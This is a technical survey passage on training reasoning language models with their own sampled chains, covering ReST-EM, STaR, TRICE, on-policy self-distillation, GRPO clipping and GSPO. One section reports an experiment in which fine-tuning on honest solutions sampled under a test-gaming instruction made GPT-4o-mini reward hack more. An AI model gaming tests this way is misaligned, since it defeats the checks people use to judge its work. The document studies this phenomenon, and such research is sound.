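Singh and colleagues state the guarantee for the lower bound, and the inequalities extend it to the success probability. It covers only the training problems and applies to the sum over all of them, so the model may get worse at some. It also assumes unlimited samples and new weights that fit the kept chains at least as well as the old weights did. ReST-EM restarts from the base model every round and stops training early, so the second condition isn't guaranteed to hold.

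For example, a model might have only three possible chains for a prompt: a correct chain A with probability 15%, another correct chain B with 5%, and a wrong chain with 80%. It then solves the prompt 20% of the time. The E-step removes the wrong chain and rescales the others, so $q$ gives A 75% and B 25%. The bound then equals $\log 0.2$, the logarithm of the success probability. After one round with a perfect M-step, the model would match $q$ and solve the prompt every time.

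A real network falls short of that, since the same weights have to serve thousands of other prompts. Suppose fine-tuning leaves A at 50%, B at 5% and the wrong chain at 45%. The bound is now

$$0.75 \log \frac{0.50}{0.75} + 0.25 \log \frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx -0.71,$$

which guarantees a success rate of at least 49%. The actual rate is 55%.

### Why the sampler stays fixed

In EM, the sampler is frozen by design. The M-step fits the model to a target distribution that depends only on the old weights. The kept chains remain valid samples from that target however much the model changes during fine-tuning, so they need no importance ratio.

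The drawback is that the learner maximizes the bound instead of the success probability. The two have the same gradient at the old weights, but their gradients differ once the weights change. In the example, A makes up 91% of the learner's correct chains after the partial update, but fine-tuning still pushes this share back towards 75%. Sampling again after every update would keep the two gradients equal and make the method an on-policy policy gradient on the logarithm of the success probability.

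Singh and colleagues also had a practical reason for switching between sampling and updating only a few times in ReST-EM. Online methods switch many times, which takes a lot of compute for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

### How much each prompt counts

The logarithm in the derivation affects how much the model learns from hard problems. In exact EM, every prompt has the same total weight because $q$ sums to 1 for each prompt. If the trainer pools the correct chains instead, a prompt solved 80% of the time contributes four times as many chains as one solved 20% of the time. Pooling corresponds to maximizing the average success rate, while equal weighting corresponds to maximizing the average log success rate.

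*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that sampling each prompt until it has a fixed number of correct chains gives an unbiased gradient for the logarithm. The paper also questions whether there is a rigorous reason to prefer the logarithm in reinforcement learning. Using it takes more computation, because hard prompts need many more samples per correct chain. For the same reason, *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of keeping whatever correct answers turn up as too coarse an approximation of the E-step.

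ReST-EM falls in between. On mathematics it samples 32 chains per problem and keeps at most 10 correct ones, so a problem the model solves 20% of the time supplies about six chains and one it solves 80% of the time supplies ten. STaR lacks this balance over the long run. Koh and colleagues ran it for ten rounds on science questions and found that the hardest problems entered training once or twice and the easiest 10 to 13 times. When they favoured hard problems, however, flawed reasoning behind correct answers became more common.

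### Related methods

Singh and colleagues explain that several other methods fit the same framework. The methods differ mainly in how they produce the chains and how often they update the sampler.

Expert iteration (2017) originally combined the model with a search procedure to find better actions than the model would choose alone, then trained the model to imitate them. Language model researchers often use the name for methods that replace the search with plain sampling and filtering. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) usually means a single round of this. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) samples and trains on one small batch of prompts at a time, keeping the highest-scoring chain for each prompt, so the model that generates the chains is never much older than the model being trained.

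Reward-weighted regression, a method from robotics, keeps every sample and weights it by the exponential of its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct chain counts about 2.7 times as much as a wrong one. The model still trains on its wrong chains, whereas filtering removes them.

### What repeated rounds add

Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM on PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 percentage points for a smaller model and 6.34 for the largest. The gains on APPS were 5.6 and 6.4 points, respectively. Training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on human-written ones, even when each source supplied only one solution per problem.

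Most of the improvement came early. On MATH, the largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would be more severe on APPS because it has a third as many problems as MATH.

They also tested whether the extra rounds helped beyond supplying more data. Sampling three times as many chains from the base model and training once gave 40.3% on MATH, 1.6 points below three ordinary rounds. Sampling from the updated model therefore seems to help a little, but the evidence is weak because the difference is small and, in another of their tests, the model did slightly worse with 4,000 training problems than with 2,000.

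Researchers disagree about whether to restart from the base model. Singh and colleagues found that restarting made no difference on APPS but helped on HumanEval, a separate programming test. In 2025, Koh and colleagues found instead that continuing from the latest model raised STaR's average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0% and used 16% less computation. Much of that gain came from one test of causal reasoning, where accuracy rose from 53.4% to 94.2%. On the other five tests in their main comparison, the average gain was about two points.

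### What RL-STaR proves

The EM guarantee allows the model to stay exactly where it is. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, prove when the loop reaches the best possible policy, using a much simplified picture of reasoning:

- Every chain has the same number of steps, every step has $M$ possible outcomes, and exactly one outcome is right.
- The model sees only the current step and none of the earlier ones.
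- At each step, the model takes the right outcome with weight $\delta$ and guesses uniformly among all $M$ with weight $1 - \delta$.
- Fine-tuning reproduces the frequencies in the kept chains exactly.

If $\delta$ is positive at every step, each round raises it at all of them, and the model approaches perfect reasoning. If the model guesses at exactly one step, it learns something about that step in the first round and keeps improving. If it guesses at two or more steps, it never improves, because the second guess cancels the effect of the first and a correct final answer therefore carries no information about either guess.

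With two steps and two outcomes per step, a round changes $\delta$ to $2\delta/(1+\delta^2)$. Starting from $\delta = 0.2$, the success rate rises from 52% to 57%, 72% and then 93% over three rounds. The share of kept chains with two wrong steps that cancel out falls from 31% to 16%, 4% and then below 1%. So in this setting the filter gradually removes bad reasoning even though it only checks answers.

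Chang and colleagues trained small models on tasks such as converting numbers to binary, and the models improved faster than predicted. The models had put extra probability on the most common steps in the data, which violates the assumption that a model fits its data exactly. Real reasoning also violates the theorem's other assumptions, because a model sees its whole chain and most problems have many valid solutions. The theorem covers only the problems in the training set, so it doesn't conflict with the overfitting on APPS.

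Experiments do support the requirement that the model start with some competence. Zelikman and colleagues couldn't get the loop started with GPT-2, even on arithmetic. Koh and colleagues report that every STaR variant they tried failed to improve Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K.

### Comparisons with on-policy training

In 2024, filtered self-training looked as good as the alternatives. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared expert iteration with PPO on two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. In each round, expert iteration sampled 96 chains per problem from a frozen Llama 2 model, removed wrong chains and duplicates, and fine-tuned from the base model. PPO sampled 1,024 chains at a time and made four passes over them, so it was only roughly on-policy. These are the percentages solved with greedy decoding,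 for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters:

| Starting point and test | Expert iteration, 7B / 13B | PPO, 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|
| After training on human solutions, GSM8K | 48 / 53 | 44 / 51 |
| No human solutions, GSM8K | 31 / 40 | 32 / 41 |
| No human solutions, SVAMP | 58 / 69 | 44 / 51 |

From the first starting point, PPO needed about 60,000 chains to reach its best accuracy, and expert iteration needed about ten times as many. Both still took around a day, because PPO used more memory and sampled more slowly. Without human solutions, PPO needed about 30,000 chains on GSM8K. Expert iteration needed about as many when it sampled 4 chains per problem instead of 96, which lowered its accuracy by only a few points.

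Havrilla and colleagues offer two explanations. Text generation has no random transitions, and imitating successful attempts is known to work well in such settings. They also think that neither method explored much beyond what the model could already do. After brief training on human solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 76% of the problems at least once in 96 attempts. PPO starting from that model reached 80%, as did expert iteration starting from a version trained longer on human solutions.

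Newer comparisons include GRPO and use stronger models. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. RAFT scored 52.3%, PPO 52.5% and GRPO 56.3%. RAFT++, a variant of RAFT that adds importance ratios and clipping, scored 56.1%. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, RAFT++ scored 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%.

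RAFT in this study sampled new chains at every iteration, just as GRPO did, so their near tie is only slight evidence about whether a model needs fresh chains. The experiment mainly tests whether it needs its wrong ones. The gain from RAFT to RAFT++ suggests that small differences between sampler and learner matter. That gain required clipping, since importance ratios without clipping did worse than plain RAFT. This contradicts the finding in *Back to Basics* that clipping is unnecessary.

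RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, but then GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues found that training only on correct chains quickly made the model's choices less varied, and that progress slowed once the model had few new solutions left to try.

*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse outcome for very small models. A model with 0.5 billion parameters trained with RAFT collapsed within 20 steps into producing extremely short outputs. Its average score on five English mathematics benchmarks fell from 19.8% to 8.7%, while GRPO raised it to 25.6%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 36.0% with RAFT and 37.3% with GRPO.

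The collapse may have come more from the scoring than from filtering itself. Their version of RAFT kept the best of eight chains even if all eight were wrong, and it gave a small reward to wrong answers in the right format. A weak model would therefore have trained on many wrong answers that a strict filter would have removed.

The clearest test of a truly frozen sampler comes from Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*. The task was to filter, transform and count ranges of numbers, and the model was Qwen3-4B-Base. RFT sampled 192 chains per problem once, from the untrained model. GRPO drew 64 fresh chains per update and used each batch for one update, 300 times in all. For the easy and mixed sets, both methods used 19,200 chains. The untrained model solved 67.3% of the test problems, and the trained models scored as follows, averaged over three runs:

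| Training problems | RFT, sampled once | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| 73 that the model sometimes solves | 66.9 | 77.8 |

RFT barely improved on the untrained model, even though Chaudhry tried nine RFT settings for each set of problems and did no tuning for GRPO. Most of GRPO's advantage was on hard problems, which had supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct chains in RFT's mixed set. This is an extreme case of the weighting problem described above.

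On the 73 problems, Chaudhry also ran RFT in three rounds, sampling from the latest model each time. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO. The rest of the gap could come from GRPO's much fresher samples or from its use of wrong chains, and this experiment can't separate the two. Freshness may account for a good part of it, since RAFT++ and GRPO nearly tied, but that comparison used different models and tasks. Chaudhry's experiment also covered only one artificial task, with at most 100 training problems.

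GRPO made the model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, much as the two methods had done for Llama 2 in 2024, but it did not enable the model to solve more problems given enough attempts. With 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 98.0% of the first 100 test problems and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

Developers still use filtered self-training as one stage of a longer process. Koh and colleagues note that the training of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 included such a stage. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical tasks, describes one between two rounds of reinforcement learning. The developers sampled chains of reasoning from the model produced by the first round and kept about a million, using a second model to reject poor reasoning. They then trained the original pretrained checkpoint on these chains and started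 the second round from the resulting model.

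## Showing the model the answer while it samples

In filtered self-training, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because there is no correct chain to keep. One way to get a correct chain is to put the answer in the prompt. The same weights generate this chain, but it is still off-policy for a model that will have to work without seeing the answer.

### Rationalization

STaR does this for every problem the model gets wrong. Zelikman and colleagues call the step rationalization, and it works as follows:

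1. Software marks the correct answer in the prompt. If the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, it writes "CORRECT" next to "grocery cart".
2. The same model writes a new chain towards that answer.
3. If the chain ends in the right answer, software removes the mark from the prompt and adds the chain to the training set, as if the model had written it unaided.

The verifier is a much weaker filter than usual when the prompt contains the answer, because the model can pass by copying the answer even if its reasoning is wrong.

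### The ratio that STaR leaves out

Zelikman and colleagues suggest reading rationalization as an "off-policy estimate" of the policy gradient, with the hinted model as the sampler. They leave the details to future work, but the importance ratio is easy to write down. If $h$ is the hint, a chain $y$ should have the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, h)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t})}.$$

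The numerator is the probability of the chain without the hint, and the denominator is its probability with the hint. STaR in effect sets $w(y) = 1$ for every chain it keeps. It also restarts from the original weights each round, which adds a second mismatch.

Suppose a model can reach the right answer in two ways. Without the hint, it writes a sound solution 2% of the time and reasons badly but still reaches the right answer 0.1% of the time. With the hint, it writes the sound solution 20% of the time and reasons badly before copying the answer 60% of the time. The verifier accepts both, so three quarters of the kept chains contain bad reasoning. The importance ratios are 0.02/0.2 = 1/10 for the sound chain and 0.001/0.6 = 1/600 for the copied one. Weighted by these ratios, the sound chain would make up 95% of the update.

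The weights would also make the update 38 times smaller, which would defeat the purpose of the hint. The true policy gradient is tiny on a problem the model almost never solves, however one samples the chains. Leaving out the weights turns the update into imitation of the hinted model, so the learner can make progress on such problems but can also learn bad reasoning.

The derivation of ReST-EM gives a lower bound on the log success probability that holds for any distribution over correct chains, including the hinted model's, so fine-tuning on hinted chains does raise a valid bound. But with hinted chains, the bound starts below the current success rate instead of equal to it. In the example, it guarantees a success rate of only 0.37% when the true rate is 2.1%, so the bound could rise substantially while the model's success rate fell.

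### Putting the ratio back

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, tried a method that includes the ratio. For each problem, a guide model sees the answer and samples several chains. Each correct chain gets the weight above, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1, and both the guide and the main model train on the weighted chains.

The chains kept getting shorter, sometimes until the model wrote no reasoning at all. Phan and colleagues attribute this to how chain-level ratios compound with length. A small sample usually misses the rare chains with enormous weights, and among the rest, the shortest chains have the largest weights.

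Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but even then the guide didn't learn to reason backwards from the answer. It wrote almost exactly what the main model would have written until the final answer, then gave the correct one whether or not it followed from the reasoning. In one run, the KL divergence between the two models was 0.61 nats over the reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final answer. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, so 42.5 nats corresponds to a typical probability ratio of about 3 × 10¹⁸.)

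Phan and colleagues' own method, TRICE, uses the hint only once per problem, to generate a first chain that it stores. Each later time the problem comes up, the current model attempts it without the hint, and a correct attempt replaces the stored chain. If the attempt fails, TRICE trains on the stored chain again, provided that chain is correct. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time therefore replaces its chain about every five visits, while hinted chains remain in use for problems it can't yet solve. TRICE also subtracts a baseline, which lets it learn from wrong attempts.

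On GSM8K, TRICE scored 74.7% and STaR 53.5%, both with a PaLM 2 model, but sampling several chains without a hint and keeping the correct ones scored 77.9%. On 27 varied reasoning tasks, TRICE scored highest at 72.8%, followed by unhinted sampling at 64.6% and STaR at 62.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute STaR's low scores mostly to its many updates on one fixed set of chains, which the model memorized, so it is hard to tell from these results how much the hint itself matters.

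### What rationalization gained

Zelikman and colleagues measured the effect of the hint more directly by running STaR with and without it. The hint raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. The gain was bigger, from 60.9% to 69.9%, when the fine-tuning prompts contained no worked examples. With hints, the final model trained on chains for 86.7% of the problems (78.2% solved unaided and 8.5% solved with the hint), compared with 69.7% without hints. The model therefore also solved more problems unaided, as one would expect if the hinted chains taught it something.

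The hint also helped GPT-J add two numbers digit by digit. Initially, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. With rationalization, it reached 32% after one round and learned to add numbers of several lengths at once. Without rationalization, it generally had to master each length before it made progress on the next.

On GSM8K, accuracy was 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, a difference of about eight of the 1,319 test problems, and the run with hints had ten more rounds. Rationalization supplied chains for only 0.5% of the training problems. GPT-J apparently could rarely write a chain that ended in the right answer even with that answer in the prompt, so the comparison barely tests training on hinted chains.

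Singh and colleagues decided against rationalization for ReST-EM because, in preliminary experiments, it substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning, though they give no figures. Instead, they sample many chains at a higher temperature, which Zelikman and colleagues had rejected for a similar reason. The difference in models may explain the disagreement. Singh and colleagues used PaLM 2, which is far stronger than Zelikman and colleagues' GPT-J and more likely to find a sound solution without being shown the answer.

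### Newer ways to train with hints

GRPO also provides no training signal on a problem when every chain fails, so several methods from 2026 add hints to it. They handle the missing ratio differently.

*Beacon* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, restores the ratio but applies it to each token separately, with the hint in the sampler's prompt but not in the learner's. This avoids multiplying ratios across thousands of tokens, but it still gives the least weight to tokens that were likely only because of the hint, some of which the model may need to learn. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the beginning of a reference solution as the hint and filters by reward instead. In its simplest form, it accepts a hinted chain only if it scores higher than every unhinted chain for the same problem. This filters out hints that don't help, but it can't detect a pasted answer.

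Another option is to leave the hint in the prompt during training, which makes the update on-policy again. The model then gets better at solving problems with hints, and the improvement has to transfer to the plain prompt. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how likely this is. They define a chain's hint reliance as

$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, h) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

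which is minus the logarithm of the importance ratio that STaR omits. If $p$ is the success rate without the hint, $p_h$ the rate with it and $\rho_c$ the average reliance of the correct hinted chains, then

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}.$$

This is the lower bound from EM in another form, and in the example above it again gives 0.37%. Success with a hint therefore guarantees success without it only if the model is fairly likely to write the same chains without the hint. For a problem that needs a factorization, the hint "try factoring the left-hand side" should have low reliance, while a hint that gives the factors does the critical step for the model.

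Xia and colleagues train a second model to write the hints. They give it the problem, a failed chain and the reference solution, and reward it more for hints that lead to both right and wrong chains with low reliance on the hint. They report better results than with GRPO and earlier hint methods for two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

### On-policy self-distillation

All of these methods sample at least some chains with the hint in view. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, reverse the arrangement. The model samples without the hint, and a copy of the model that sees a reference solution then scores every token. They call this on-policy self-distillation, or OPSD. (Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher.)

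The copy writes nothing. At each position in the chain, it reads the problem, the solution and the tokens so far, and computes its own probabilities for the next token. The loss is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, h, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

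Here $h$ is the reference solution, $\theta_0$ are the weights at the start of training, which the copy keeps, and $D$ is usually the KL divergence. The gradient passes only through the learner's next-token probabilities. The prefixes need no importance ratio because the learner generated them, although sampling at a temperature of 1.1 introduces a small mismatch.

A variant looks only at the tokens the learner actually wrote. It is a policy gradient in which token $t$ has the advantage

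$$A_t = \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This is the hint reliance of a single token, except that the weights are frozen. STaR omits the correction that hint reliance would provide, but here hint reliance is the reward. This reward gives the model something to learn at every token, even in chains that end in a wrong answer, which STaR would discard.

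The student's and teacher's predictions differed far more at words such as "wait" and "maybe" than at mathematical words. For the smallest model, the average KL divergence was 0.85 at words like these and 0.14 at mathematical words. Zhao and colleagues therefore cap how much each possible next token can add to the loss; training could collapse without the cap.

They trained three Qwen3 models and tested them on three competition mathematics exams, with these average percentages:

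| Model size | Before training | GRPO, best | OPSD, 100 steps | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The "best" columns use the highest test scores seen during training, so they somewhat overstate performance. After 100 steps, OPSD was clearly ahead of GRPO only on the smallest model. But it required much less sampling, with one chain of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight chains of up to 16,000 for GRPO. Zhao and colleagues warn that training for more than 100 steps can make performance collapse.

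### Where the gains come from

Qwen3 models have a setting called thinking mode, which makes them reason at length before answering. During training, Zhao and colleagues turned it off for the student and on for the teacher, and then they tested the student with it on. The student could therefore have learned to imitate thinking mode instead of learning from the solution.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tested this on the same three sizes of Qwen3. The models averaged 53.5% on four competition exams before training, with thinking mode on. After training, they scored as follows in the same mode:

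| Student's thinking mode | Teacher's thinking mode | Teacher sees the solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | yes | 56.2 |
| off | on | no | 55.4 |
| on | on | yes | 50.7 |
| on | off | yes | 36.6 |

Most of the gain remained when the teacher had no solution, but it turned into a decline when the teacher and student both used thinking mode. This is fairly strong evidence that the original improvement came mainly from the difference in modes.

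The content of the hint mattered surprisingly little. With the teacher and student in the same mode, Li and colleagues gave the teacher only a final answer, which was sometimes wrong. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers and to between 40.8% and 42.2% with wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to between 56.9% and 58.9%, whether the answers were correct or wrong. Across five models, a full solution to the right problem raised the average by 0.9 points when training chains had at most 256 tokens. With chains of up to 1,024 tokens, a solution to either the right problem or an unrelated one lowered the average by 1.0 point.

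A bigger difference between teacher and student didn't improve results either. For Qwen3-1.7B, adding a full reasoning trace to the solution in the teacher's prompt raised the initial KL divergence from 0.141 to 0.218 but lowered the trained model's accuracy from 35.3% to 30.8%.

OPSD failed worst when Li and colleagues applied it to models they had fine-tuned themselves. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of the mathematics problems after fine-tuning but only 2.0% after OPSD. Only 3.4% of its outputs still had the required answer format. Training the same fine-tuned model with GRPO instead left accuracy nearly unchanged, at 33.7%. On programming problems, OPSD hurt a similar model much less, lowering its score from 64.2% to 61.3%.

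OPSD did use much less compute than GRPO. Fifty steps on Qwen3-1.7B took 0.66 GPU-hours, compared with 114 for GRPO, and gave slightly higher accuracy on mathematics (38.0% versus 37.1%). On Qwen3-8B, OPSD lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 60.8%, while GRPO lowered it only to 63.4%. So OPSD may be worth a quick try on a small model, but it isn't a dependable replacement for GRPO.

### Whether a hinted copy is a teacher

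The hinted copy is a teacher in the sense that the student learns to match its distribution, using the same loss it would use with a larger model, and the verifier isn't used. But the copy has the student's initial weights, so it can't supply skills the model lacked. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the copy can't give useful guidance on a problem it can't follow even with the solution.

The source of the hint matters more. In STaR, the hint is the final answer, which any verifier that checks answers also needs. In OPSD, it is a complete worked solution, and Zhao and colleagues describe fine-tuning on those same solutions as distillation from the more powerful model that wrote them. A stronger model's work therefore reaches the student through the teacher's prompt. We would call it self-training when the copy sees only the answer, and indirect distillation when the copy reads a stronger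 model's solution. Li and colleagues' results with wrong answers suggest that rather little of the solution reaches the student, at least in the settings they tried.

### Changing the prompt can spread unwanted behaviour

The hint doesn't have to be an answer. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which the sampling prompt encouraged reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The model was GPT-4o-mini, and each programming problem came with several tests, one of them wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write code that treated the wrong test as a special case. The experiment had four steps:

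1. The model wrote solutions under an instruction to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution". It did so in 28% of its solutions.
2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, and removed the hacks using another language model as a judge and then checking by hand. This left 146 honest solutions, with their reasoning.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, either with the original instruction in the prompt or without it. They call the second version re-contextualized training.
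4. They tested both models on new problems of the same kind.

Training on honest examples with the original instruction made the model hack less, as expected. Re-contextualized training made it hack significantly more than it had before training, even though every example ended in honest code.

The reasoning in the chains probably explains much of this. Half of the chains mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. Such remarks are presumably more likely with the instruction than without it, so their importance ratios under the plain prompt would be below 1. Fine-tuning still gave them full weight, and the filter couldn't screen them out because it checked only the code. In rationalization, pasted answers pass the filter in the same way.

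With the same 146 solutions, re-contextualized training increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. A model that already reasons about the tests learns less from the reasoning and more from the honest code. In every model, though, re-contextualized training led to more hacking than training with the original instruction, so the effect is unlikely to depend entirely on hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up from its own text.

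The evidence comes from one small dataset and a multiple-choice version of it. Nobody reran the training with the reasoning removed, which would directly test whether the reasoning is responsible. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. In principle, the same prompt swap could also be useful. If the sampling prompt forbids special-casing and the training prompt permits it, the model trains on honest reasoning chains under a prompt where it would otherwise have written fewer of them.

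## Several updates on one batch: PPO and GRPO

A model's own chains can become off-policy when the prompt changes, but a far more common cause is making several updates on one large batch of samples. This keeps the hardware busy and spreads the computation used for sampling over more updates. Trainers usually manage the resulting mismatch with clipping, a rule from PPO that GRPO also uses.

### From PPO to GRPO

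In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to make several passes over each batch, but repeating the plain policy gradient step on the same data often ruined the policy by changing it too much. They solved this problem by using importance ratios with clipping.

PPO's second network, which estimates values, is usually about as big as the language model itself. GRPO drops it and compares chains for the same prompt instead. The sampler writes a group of $G$ chains, and chain $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

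$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

Suppose the sampler generates eight chains and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct chain has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. With only one correct chain, the advantages would be +2.65 and −0.38, so a correct chain gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer.

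Every token in a chain shares the chain's advantage. The importance ratio, however, is separate for each token: $w_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in chain $i$ under the learner, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the sampler, $\mu$. Each token contributes the term

$$\min\Big(A_i\,w_{i,t},\ A_i\,\mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\Big).$$

GRPO averages these terms over the tokens of each chain, then over the chains in the group, and maximizes the result, often with a small KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit. A common choice is $\epsilon = 0.2$, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

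### What clipping does and doesn't do

The minimum makes clipping one-sided. Here are three tokens from the example, with $\epsilon = 0.2$:

| Token | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a correct chain | 1.5 | 2.60 | 2.08 | none |
| In a wrong chain | 0.5 | −0.29 | −0.46 | none |
| In a wrong chain | 3 | −1.73 | −0.69 | full |

In the first two rows, the clipped term is smaller, and because it is a constant, its gradient is zero. Both tokens have already moved a long way in the intended direction, so they no longer contribute to the update. The third token has moved in the wrong direction. It belongs to a wrong chain but is now three times as likely as when the sampler wrote it. This can happen because updates on other chains change the same model weights. Here the unclipped term is smaller, so the token keeps its full gradient, multiplied by 3.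 This multiplier has no upper limit, which causes trouble when wrong chains are very stale.

Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling. The learner and the sampler are still the same model, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient of $w_{i,t}A_i$ is $A_i \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which is the REINFORCE step (with GRPO's scaling). A trainer that makes only one update per batch would therefore behave the same without clipping, apart from small numerical differences between the sampling and training software.

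Clipping also can't pull the model back once it has gone too far. If one large step raises a good token's probability from 30% to 45%, its ratio is 1.5 and clipping sets its gradient to zero, which doesn't move the probability back towards 30%. Updates on other tokens can raise it further, as can the optimizer's momentum, which repeats part of earlier steps. A KL penalty measured from the sampler would pull it back.

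The limits also affect tokens unevenly. A good token that starts at 1% probability loses its gradient once it passes 1.2%, while one that starts at 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%.

Despite these gaps, clipping worked well in the original tests. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

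### The prefix, and GSPO's whole-chain ratio

Clipping doesn't limit the error that comes from leaving the prefix out of the token-level ratio. Suppose the learner assigns each of 500 tokens a probability 0.2% lower than the sampler did. Every ratio is then 0.998, which is within the clipping limits. But the learner generates the whole prefix only 37% as often as the sampler (0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and the weight on token 501 doesn't account for that difference.

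Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, from the team behind the Qwen models, object to token-level ratios on other grounds. Importance weighting works by averaging over many samples, they argue, but GRPO has only one sampled token for each prefix, so its weights mostly add noise. They also argue that the correction should apply to the same unit as the reward, which is the whole chain. Their method, GSPO, uses the ratio

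$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\mu(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i},$$

which is the geometric mean of the chain's token ratios. Every token in the chain gets this same weight, and clipping keeps or drops the chain as a whole.

The argument about noise is only partly convincing. A single weighted token is a noisy estimate, but it is right on average given its prefix, and a batch contains many tokens. The missing prefix probability causes a bias that averaging can't remove, and GSPO doesn't restore that probability either. Taking the root keeps GSPO's weights manageable but gives up most of the correction. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens at +1%, the true chain ratio is about 21,000, while GSPO's is 1.01.

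The clipping limits therefore have to be very small. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 in their GRPO comparison run. The upper limit still allows the probability of a whole 1,000-token chain to grow by a factor of about 1.5, and that of a 10,000-token chain by a factor of about 55.

"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using four updates per batch. GSPO trained stably and scored higher than GRPO for the same amount of computation, both in training and on mathematics and programming benchmarks, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The paper reports these results as training curves for one model, so it is hard to say how large or general the advantage is.

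GSPO's clearest practical benefit is for mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In the 30-billion-parameter model, each update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same chain, which made single-token ratios fluctuate. GRPO needed a workaround that stored the sampler's choice of experts and reused it when computing the ratios. GSPO trained without this workaround because averaging over a chain reduces the fluctuations.

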